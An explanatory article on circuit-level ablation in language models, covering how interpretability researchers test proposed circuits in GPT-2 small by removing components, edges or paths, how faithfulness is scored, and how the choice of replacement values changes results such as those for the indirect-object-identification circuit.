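# Circuit-level ablation in language models: removing computational pathways and testing minimal sufficient circuits

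## What is a circuit in a language model, and what does removing one test?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A circuit is a small set of the network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for one task, such as working out which person in a sentence received a gift. Circuit-level ablation tests that proposal by switching off either everything outside the circuit or the circuit itself, then measuring how well the model still does the task. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out the algorithms trained networks run.

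Circuit researchers have studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, more often than any other model. It has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its small size helps because a single study can require running the model many thousands of times.

### A transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer starts with twelve attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. To update a position, a head computes a query vector there and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key sets how much the head draws from that position's value vector, which carries the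 information being moved. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately.

Neither the heads nor the MLP block overwrite the vector they receive. They add their output to it. At any depth, then, the vector at a given position equals the original embedding of the token plus the outputs of all the components so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The addition matters because every component starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix of its own weights, and matrix multiplication distributes over a sum. If the stream holds an embedding e and two earlier outputs a and b, a later component with input weights W receives

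W(e + a + b) = We + Wa + Wb.

The term Wa is the contribution of the first component alone, and it has the same form whether that component is one layer back or ten. The contribution stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative, so any component can feed any later one directly. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each component reads it, but this is only a slight complication.

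This turns the model into a graph of 158 nodes: the 144 heads, the 12 MLP blocks, the input embedding and the output. An edge runs from each node to every node downstream of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the number of edges as 32,491. The total follows from how the components connect. With layers numbered from 0 to 11, there are 1 + 13l nodes before layer l: the input and 13 components from each earlier layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and do not feed each other, but that layer's MLP block receives their outputs too. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs, so every earlier node connects to it by three edges.

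| Receiving nodes | Calculation | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 12 heads × 3 inputs × the sum of (1 + 13l) over the layers = 36 × 870 | 31,320 |
| MLP blocks | the sum of (13 + 13l) over the layers = 13 × 78 | 1,014 |
| Output | 1 + 144 + 12 | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

Most of these edges join one head to another. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts 28,512 head-to-head edges in GPT-2, and its statistical test identifies 1,051 of them as links. An edge represents a possible influence, and many edges may have very little effect.

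The number of edges also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a GPT-2 graph with 2,041 edges, which is the total if all the heads in a layer share one input (870 + 1,014 + 157). *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position, which produces roughly 593,000 edges on one set of short prompts. A circuit with "1% of the edges" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

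### Keeping the circuit and removing it

If a language model is viewed as a graph, a circuit is a chosen subset of its nodes and edges, and the circuit's complement is everything else in the model. Consider the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", whose natural continuation is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and propose a circuit of 26 attention heads for it.

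Researchers disagree somewhat about what else the word "circuit" should imply. Hanna and colleagues describe a circuit as the minimal subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) require only a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the performance, and they warn that the result depends on how the researcher draws the graph, selects edges and measures success. The looser definition fits practice better, since few studies prove that no smaller circuit would work.

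Ablation means replacing a component's or an edge's signal with a value that lacks the information the task needs. One common source of such values is a counterfactual prompt, which matches the original except for a change that alters the right answer. For the sentence above, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". Grammar and length stay the same, but Mary and John are now about equally likely recipients. The experimenter runs the model on this prompt first and stores every component's output. (Some studies insert zeros or averages instead, and the choice can change the result.)

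To keep only the circuit, the experimenter then runs the model on the original prompt while controlling what enters each node. For a receiving node v, the input becomes

input to v = Σ [ i·z + (1 − i)·z′ ],

where the sum covers all the edges into v. For each edge, z is the sending node's output in the present run, z′ is its stored output from the counterfactual prompt, and i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every i at 1, this is the ordinary model on the original prompt. With every i at 0, it is the ordinary model on the counterfactual prompt, a condition that researchers call the empty circuit. Note that z comes from the present run. If a circuit omits an edge that one of its own heads depends on, that head produces a degraded output and passes it on, so the test catches the omission.

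If the model still answers "Mary" with the complement ablated, the circuit is sufficient for the task. The opposite experiment ablates the circuit and leaves the complement running. If the model then fails, the circuit is necessary. Standards for failure vary. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) counts a circuit as necessary if removing its heads lowers performance at all, whereas *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for a complement whose score is close to random.

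These are different questions, as a model with two routes shows. Suppose routes A and B share no components, and a researcher has found only A. In one possible design, the output is right if either route delivers the name, while in a second, the output needs both routes.

| Design | Keep only A | Remove only A |
|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough (OR) | Task survives, so A is sufficient | Task survives, so A is not necessary |
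| Both routes are needed (AND) | Task fails, so A is not sufficient | Task fails, so A is necessary |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the OR case to explain how a faithful circuit can miss part of the mechanism. Either route alone passes the sufficiency test, so a search that rewards small circuits tends to discard the other. Removing the circuit then reveals the omission, because the model can still perform the task through the discarded route. They also describe a third arrangement, in which the routes' effects add together. The model then retains part of its performance whether the experimenter keeps only A or removes it, so both results need a graded score.

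Real models seem to contain both OR and AND designs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare OR gates to redundant backup heads, and AND gates to components that depend on each other in series. They illustrate the AND case with a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds only to the combination.

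The necessity test needs a control for circuit size, because removing enough of any model will break it. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an automated search policy on some tasks in GPT-2 small and then applied it to seven others, where it returned circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges. Removing the circuit collapsed the behaviour on all seven tasks, with scores between −0.05 and 0.04. Khadka also kept random subgraphs of the same size in place of the circuits, and these scored 0.00. This shows that the particular edges matter for sufficiency. A control for necessity would remove an equally large random set of edges and check that the model can still do the task.

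### Putting a number on what survives

Ablation usually reduces performance only partly, so the experiments need to measure by how much. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference.

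Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the alternatives when measures disagree. Components add to the model's output, so their effects on the logit difference roughly add up too. If a component raises the logits of names in general, its effect cancels out because it raises both logits. However, the logit difference doesn't take any other words into account. If a circuit gave "Mary" and "John" a tenth of their usual probability each and spread the remainder over the rest of the vocabulary, its logit difference would match the full model's even though it would rarely output "Mary".

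Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence registers that kind of change. It compares the full model's probabilities P with the circuit's probabilities Q over the whole vocabulary:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) ), summed over all tokens t.

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure to decide which edges can be removed from a circuit. The measure penalises a circuit for performing either better or worse than the model, but it also penalises changes unrelated to the task.

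To compare circuits across tasks, researchers rescale the chosen measure m so that the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 3.6, the empty circuit 0.1 and the circuit under test 2.9. The circuit's faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so it preserves 80% of the performance that the ablation could have destroyed. The necessity test uses the same formula with the complement in place of C. If the complement alone reaches 0.45, it scores 0.1, and most of the performance depended on the circuit. If the complement also reaches 2.9, the model probably has a second route.

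The score has no upper or lower limit, although it looks like a percentage. It exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the model, which can easily happen because some components push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit difference on IOI prompts. In the invented case, a circuit without such heads might reach 4.3, for a faithfulness of 1.2. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports that one circuit scores 3.48 on one type of garden-path sentence (a sentence whose opening invites a misreading) and 0.20 on another. A circuit that scores 3.48 describes the model no better than one with a low score, because its preference is more than three times as strong as the model's.

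A score is below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty circuit. In the invented case, a logit difference of −0.6 gives a score of −0.2. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured a score of −0.17 when they tested an addition circuit from Llama-3.1-8B on a task about which object is in which box (*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*).

Faithfulness scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers may treat the baseline differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes an older score, the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, with no baseline subtracted. A negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. When a baseline is subtracted, the meaning of 0 depends on the counterfactual prompt. For example, if the prompt reverses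 the answer, the empty circuit might have a logit difference of −3.6 and the full model 3.6. A circuit so damaged that it gives both names equal logits would then have a logit difference of 0 and a faithfulness of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this effect and advise checking the logits of the two answers individually.

### From lesions to circuits

The reasoning behind ablation is older than neural networks. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what an animal or a patient loses when that region is damaged. Allen Newell brought the word "ablation" into artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Some of the tools came from network pruning, which deletes parts of a model that it doesn't need. Conmy and colleagues adapted two pruning methods, one that ranks attention heads by importance and one that learns which components to mask. The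 idea of a circuit came from image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph" made up of features and the weights that join them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity that stands for something recognisable. They traced, for instance, how a vision model builds curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors. Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to small transformers without MLP blocks, and ablated whole classes of paths to measure what chains of attention heads contributed. Wang and colleagues then used attention heads as nodes instead of features, because heads, though coarser, could be switched off directly.

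Removing a single component is a narrower test than removing a circuit, because it shows only whether the model can manage without that component while every other part is intact. Heimersheim and Nanda regard such tests as a way to find candidates, and they rely on experiments that change many components at once for confirmation. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well on the IOI task when they knocked out any single MLP block except the first, but could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the later blocks together.

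## How is a pathway removed, and what is put in its place?

Ablating a component changes the input of every later component that reads from it. If a researcher switches off head 7.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 7, head 9, counting from 0), the change reaches 48 later heads, five MLP blocks and the output. If performance falls, the researcher learns that the head matters, but not which of its connections do. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to test one connection at a time. It changes the signal from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver and keeps the original values on the other routes.

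### Path patching, step by step

Suppose the sender is head 7.9 and the receiver is the query input of head 9.9, which determines where head 9.9 attends. The experiment needs two prompts. One is an ordinary IOI sentence, and the other uses the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name is the natural answer.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Start a third run on the original prompt. Hold every head at its stored original output, except head 7.9, which gets its output from the second prompt.
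3. Let the MLP blocks and normalisation steps recompute during this third run. Record the query that head 9.9 would form, and discard everything else.
4. Run the model on the original prompt once more, with the recorded query in place of head 9.9's own. Everything downstream recomputes as usual.

The drop in logit difference from the ordinary run to the last run measures the importance of the connection. Wang and colleagues averaged this drop over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

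Step 2 isolates the direct connection from head 7.9 to head 9.9. Without it, head 7.9 could change a head in layer 8, which could then change head 9.9, and the effect measured for the direct connection would include this indirect path. Indirect paths through MLP blocks remain because those blocks are recomputed. Wang and colleagues accepted this because the task consists of moving names between positions, which attention heads do. Researchers who treat MLP blocks as nodes freeze them too, and path patching then replaces a single edge.

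The first two runs can be reused for every sender, but each new pair of sender and receiver requires two more. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first prunes heads that look irrelevant to the task and patches only the rest, which reduced the computation needed for the search by 60% to 93%.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of complete paths from input to output. Their running example is a network with two blocks, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

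output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each occurrence its own copy makes the paths separately adjustable:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

The experimenter cuts the path through both blocks by feeding the counterfactual prompt into x₃ and the original prompt into the other three inputs. Removing all of f₁ would require changing x₂ as well.

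A claim about a mechanism can be stated as a list of paths that matter. The experimenter replaces the activations along all other paths with those from a counterfactual prompt and measures the average change in the output, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the average unexplained effect. They tested this method on induction, the ability to continue "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" with "athan". In the standard account, one head records which token came before each position, and a later head uses that record to find the earlier "N" and copy what followed it. In a small two-layer model without MLP blocks, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of what the copying heads contributed. Adding paths for longer matches, for indirect routes to the current token, and for one head's tendency to repeat earlier words raised the figure to 73.5%. Ablating whole heads would have confirmed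 that they matter but missed most of this detail about the paths.

### Removing a component, an edge or a whole path

In a deeper network, an edge is still a fairly coarse unit, because cutting it affects every path that runs through it. For example, cutting the edge from MLP block 0 to MLP block 1 changes the output of block 1, and that change spreads to everything that reads from block 1.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), remove one path and leave the others alone. Consider a path from the input embedding a through components b and c to the output. Let x be each node's ordinary input and f the function it computes. The method calculates a change at each step and passes it only to the next node on the path:

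Δa = −f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

The first line removes the message from a. The second computes how b's output would differ without that message, and the third does the same for c. Finally, the experimenter adds Δc to the stream just before the logits. All other components keep receiving b's and c's original outputs. To use a counterfactual prompt instead of deleting the path, the experimenter changes the first line to Δa = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a).

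| Unit removed | What changes | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Every later component that reads from it | 156 |
| Edge | One receiver, and then everything that reads from that receiver | 32,491 |
| Path | Only the signal along one chain from input to output | About 2.7 × 10²² |

We can count the paths using the graph in the previous section. At each layer, a path can skip the layer (1 way), pass through one of the 36 head inputs (36 ways), or enter the MLP block, either directly or after a head (37 ways). Each layer multiplies the number of paths by 74, so 12 layers give 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²², paths.

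There are too many paths to test them all, so Brunello and colleagues build paths backwards from the output and extend only those whose effect exceeds a threshold. On the IOI task, they recovered 97.5% of the components in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but only 47.6% of its edges. They also tested their method on a public benchmark that measures the distance between a circuit and the full model, where 0 is best. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the method scored 0.28 when it deleted paths and 0.02 when it replaced their values with those from a counterfactual prompt. Ordinary edge patching with counterfactual prompts also scored 0.02. On a larger model, Qwen-2.5, both versions did poorly (0.58 and 0.57, against 0.72 for random circuits), perhaps because the search covered too few paths. So paths, though a finer unit than edges, have not yet produced better circuits. In GPT-2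 small, the choice of replacement values made far more difference, although the benchmark gives counterfactual values an advantage because its own tests use them.

### Why removing one edge depends on the others

The residual stream is a sum, which suggests that an experimenter could subtract one edge's contribution without affecting the rest. Layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each component reads the stream, breaks this independence. Wang and colleagues give its formula as

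LN(x) = (x − x̄) / √( Σ (xⱼ − x̄)² ),

where x̄ is the mean of the vector's entries. A learned linear map follows. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so changing one contribution rescales all the others.

For example, suppose a receiver's input is the sum of two vectors, a = (3, −3, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, 4, −4). The entries of the sum already average zero, and the divisor is √(9 + 9 + 16 + 16) ≈ 7.07. The first entry, which comes entirely from a, becomes 3 / 7.07 ≈ 0.42. If the experimenter sets b to zero, the divisor falls to √18 ≈ 4.24 and the same entry becomes 0.71. The signal from a has grown by two thirds, although a itself has not changed. The measured effect of removing a therefore depends on whether b has already been removed.

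Freezing the scale avoids this. The experimenter stores the divisor from the ordinary run, here 7.07, and uses it even if the stream changes. The first entry then stays at 0.42 with or without b, and the effects of several edges on the receiver's input add up exactly. They may still interact inside the receiver, which is not linear. The drawback is that the model itself would recompute the divisor when the stream changed. A frozen scale is suited to measuring how much one edge contributes to an input in the intact model. Recomputing the scale, as Wang and colleagues do, shows how the model behaves once its stream has changed.

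Cutting one edge among many barely changes the normalisation divisor, but a sufficiency test may cut thousands at once. Replacing them with zeros shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation amplifies whatever is left. Values from another prompt are usually about as large as the originals, so the divisor changes less. A search algorithm can also select a cut only because it rescales the remaining edges.

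### Four replacement values

Let A(x) be a component's output on prompt x, and x′ the counterfactual prompt matched to x. The four common ablations replace A(x) as follows:

- Zero ablation: A(x) → 0
- Mean ablation: A(x) → the average of A(X) over a set of reference prompts X
- Counterfactual ablation: A(x) → A(x′)
- Optimal ablation: A(x) → a*, the constant that harms the model least

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these and define the constant by a minimisation:

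a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ].

Here M(x) is the full model's output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them, for instance by KL divergence. The expectation E averages over the task's prompts.

A toy case shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a component outputs a single number h, which is 4 on a prompt with the answer "Mary" and 2 on a matching prompt with the answer "John". The rest of the model turns h into a score of h² − 10, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The intact model scores +6 on the first prompt and −6 on the second, so it gets both right. The two prompts are equally common, each is the other's counterfactual, and L is the squared change in the score.

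| Ablation | Value inserted (Mary prompt, John prompt) | Score on Mary prompt | Score on John prompt | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2 | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Zero | 0, 0 | −10 | −10 | 136 |
| Mean | 3, 3 | −1 | −1 | 37 |
| Counterfactual | 2, 4 | −6 | +6 | 144 |
| Optimal | 3.16, 3.16 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Zero ablation makes the model choose John on both prompts, with more confidence than it ever has when intact. The component never outputs anything near zero, so zero is not a neutral replacement here. The mean removes the information about which name is right, but the squaring step leaves a slight lean towards John. The counterfactual value makes the model choose the wrong name on both prompts. A prompt with a neutral third name would probably insert a value between 2 and 4 and push the model less strongly towards the wrong name. The optimal value, √10, leaves the model with no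 preference.

Each type of ablation tests something different. Zero ablation tests whether the model can work without any output from the component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and each prompt's deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study deliberately uses zero ablation as an aggressive test, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

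Mean ablation tests whether the model needs the information that varies across the reference prompts, so the result depends on which prompts are chosen. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because a name occurs twice in every IOI sentence and averaging over those would have preserved that clue. They also computed a separate mean for each template, since the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

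Counterfactual ablation tests whether the component carries the difference between two particular prompts. It preserves whatever the prompts share, such as their grammar. Optimal ablation measures how well the rest of the model could perform if the component supplied no information about the current prompt.

### What optimal ablation changes

Li and Janson argue for their method by distinguishing two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information the model needs, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed model may treat the prompt as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how important the component was.

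Zero, mean and optimal ablation remove all the information the component carries about the current prompt, because the inserted value does not depend on that prompt. So does resample ablation, Li and Janson's term for inserting the component's output on a random prompt from the same task. (Other papers use that name for counterfactual ablation.) Among all such methods, optimal ablation gives the lowest loss. Inserting random values gives an average of the losses from inserting each value as a constant, and that average cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Any loss above the optimum must therefore come from spoofing. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because x′ resembles x and can carry information about it.

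No formula yields a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, for the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. By this measure, most of the loss from these older methods was due to spoofing. But the loss from optimal ablation was 88.9% of the loss from counterfactual ablation, and these two methods ranked the components in nearly the same order.

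The effect on circuits is also large. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits under each type of ablation, using one constant per component for all its removed edges. At 1,000 edges, the circuits found under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than those found under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit also compared more favorably under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss, than under the other ablations, where the search found circuits with fewer edges and 84% to 85% less loss.

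Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it was. That seems plausible, but their method also has a weakness. Each constant is a vector of 768 numbers, fitted to make the circuit succeed. It cannot indicate which name is right on a given prompt, but it can keep the rest of the network in a state that suits the task. A low loss shows that the circuit can do the task with this help, which the intact model may not provide.

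### How far published scores move

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, tests how much these choices matter for circuits that other researchers had already published. It lists six decisions behind any ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace components, edges or paths
- which value to insert
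- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to damage a run on the original prompt or repair a run on the counterfactual one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement

The seven earlier studies that it compares used seven different combinations.

The main case is the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. They described the circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but tested it by mean-ablating whole components. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways.

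| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of components | Much higher, with a median well above 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Insert counterfactual values instead of means | Lower, although the difference is significant only for components |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the mean | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

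Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The first row is a problem for the published result, because ablating edges at specific positions is the test that best matches what Wang and colleagues proposed. Miller and colleagues think Wang's group would have trusted the circuit less if they had seen such scores, and might have chosen different edges.

The size of the reference set has a surprisingly strong effect. A set of about four prompts reproduces the 87% figure, and larger sets raise it. In a post about the paper, the researchers suggest that an average over a few prompts is still biased towards particular wrong names, while an average over more prompts only erases the information. Such a bias is a form of spoofing, which the method is meant to avoid.

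The last row of the table depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit recovers 89%. If recovery is calculated for each prompt first, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided can dominate the second calculation, and a few of the real prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Even without these outliers, the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points, and sentences that introduce the repeated name first scored higher than those that introduce it second.

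Two other circuits were just as sensitive to the choice of replacement values. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. When Miller and colleagues ablated its edges, it scored much better with mean values than with counterfactual ones. The other helps Pythia-2.8B identify which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the entire model left accuracy at about 33%, the same as guessing. With counterfactual values, accuracy fell to 0%, because each value came from an athlete in a different sport and steered the model to that sport. An accuracy of 20% would therefore be worse than ablating the entire model if mean values were used, but a partial success with counterfactual values.

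### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues argue that a task is defined by both the prompts and the choice of ablation. To complete an IOI sentence, a model has to determine that a name comes next and then pick the right one. Zero ablation removes both kinds of information from the complement, so the circuit must do both. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves the first kind in place, so the circuit only has to choose between names. The dataset used to compute the mean also matters. In a discussion of the paper, the researchers agreed that averages over ordinary web text would work like zeros here, since such text doesn't indicate that a name comes next.

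Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled directly from a known program instead of trained, so researchers can read off the correct circuit. At each position, the program computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the token positions. These positions are the same in every prompt, so counterfactual ablation replaces the signal with an identical one, and the circuit can leave out the edge. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include the edge because ablating it destroys the position information.

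Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in the correct answer when they tested three search algorithms that relied on counterfactual values, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the correct answer and let all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) applies the same lesson by defining circuit evaluation only for a stated setting, which specifies which signals to replace and where the new values come from.

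In a trained model, the difference can be much larger than one edge. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, deletes edges that have little effect on the output. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran it on the IOI task in GPT-2 small with both kinds of replacement. They used the same threshold (0.00398) for both and averaged over runs that visited the heads in different orders.

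| Replacement | Average edges kept | Share of all edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 353.4 | 1.09% | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,194.7 | 6.76% | 87.50% |

The circuits under zero ablation were six times as large and slightly less accurate. This is expected if the ablation helps define the task, because the larger circuits have to supply everything that the counterfactual prompt otherwise provides. But the comparison probably overstates the difference, because inserting a zero tends to disturb the output more than inserting a natural value. More edges therefore exceed the same threshold, including some whose removal only disrupts the model.

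Chen, Jin and colleagues nevertheless use zero ablation for most of their tests. They point out that counterfactual values leave much of the original information in the complement, so a circuit that passes the test may still fail when it runs alone. This objection is reasonable if a circuit is supposed to be a self-contained mechanism, but it matters less to a researcher who wants to know how the model distinguishes Mary from John.

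### Values the model never produces

Treating the ablation as part of the task works only if the model responds sensibly to the inserted values. A network learns to handle the activations that real text produces, so an unnatural value in one place can push later components into states they never normally enter. We may learn little about any task from the resulting errors.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared natural and unnatural replacements on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small usually continues with a larger number. They wanted to know which heads use the value of the first number. For the natural replacements, they patched in signals from the same sentence with a different number. For the unnatural ones, they added random noise to the number's embedding, which may then no longer represent a number.

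| Heads changed | Chance of a numerical continuation with another number | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| 6.1 | 88.3% | 83.9% |
| All | 88.1% | 26.9% |

Heads 5.6 and 6.1 looked important when the replacement was noise, but when it was another number, the probability of a numerical continuation was almost unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that the two heads help to recognise that a number is present, whatever its value. If so, the result with noise was correct but did not address the question they were asking. They add that nobody can be certain which of the two methods describes the mechanism better without knowing the true mechanism.

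The damage can be far worse when an experiment cuts most of the model at once. Bayat Makou and colleagues set 71% to 95% of the edges to zero in models with at least 410 million parameters, and accuracy fell to 0.5% or less. When they used mean values instead of zeros, accuracy stayed between 14% and 68%, and when they zeroed the outputs of whole components, it stayed between 35% and 90%. They attribute the collapse from zeroing edges to activations outside the range the models normally produce. A researcher who only zeroed edges might have concluded that the circuits were worthless.

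Natural values can be more disruptive than artificial ones. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the most task-relevant 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with counterfactual values reduced accuracy more than using zeros or means, because the counterfactual values steered the model towards a specific wrong answer. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tested four kinds of counterfactual on protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, and found that the choice affected the circuit's apparent size more than the mechanism it revealed.

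Repeating an experiment with a second replacement value is an easy way to check whether the result depends on the first. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mainly uses zero ablation, but it reruns its central experiments with means because zero is not necessarily a neutral value for a component. Sometimes the choice makes no difference. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model sees worked examples in which every sum is one too high and learns to add the extra one itself. The model stopped adding the extra one and got every ordinary sum right whether the heads responsible were ablated with zeros, with means or with values matched to each prompt.

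## How is a circuit found and tested by hand?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand. They started at the output of GPT-2 small and worked backwards, looking at each step for the heads that fed into the ones they had just found. They then proposed three criteria for judging the circuit, and many later circuit tests derive from these.

A person could do the task by listing the names in the sentence, discarding any name that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does something similar. Their prompts came from 15 templates, filled with common first names, places and objects. Each template had an ABBA version, in which the recipient comes first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), and a BABA version, in which the giver comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to").

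### Tracing the heads backwards

Path patching measures a head's direct effect on the output when the receiver is the final state of the residual stream. Wang and colleagues ran this test on every head at the last word of the prompt, "to". The logit difference fell sharply when they replaced the signal from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, and rose when they replaced the signal from 10.7 or 11.10.

They called the first three name mover heads. These heads attend mostly to the right name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position and multiplied it by the weights that determine what a head writes, as if the head attended only to that position. The name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average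 head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

A head that copies whatever it attends to gives the right answer only if something steers its attention. The query at "to" controls where the name movers attend, so the researchers next patched the paths from other heads into that query. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When the researchers patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

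The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they could be passing on either the name itself or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by taking the outputs of these heads from altered prompts. Let p be 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to Mary's position instead. Let t be 1 if the name signal is the original, 0 if it is an unrelated name and −1 if it is "Mary". The logit difference was then roughly

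2.31p + 0.99t,

with an average error of 7% of its normal value. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. When both signals were reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, almost the mirror image of the usual 3.55, and the model favoured John about as strongly as it normally favours Mary.

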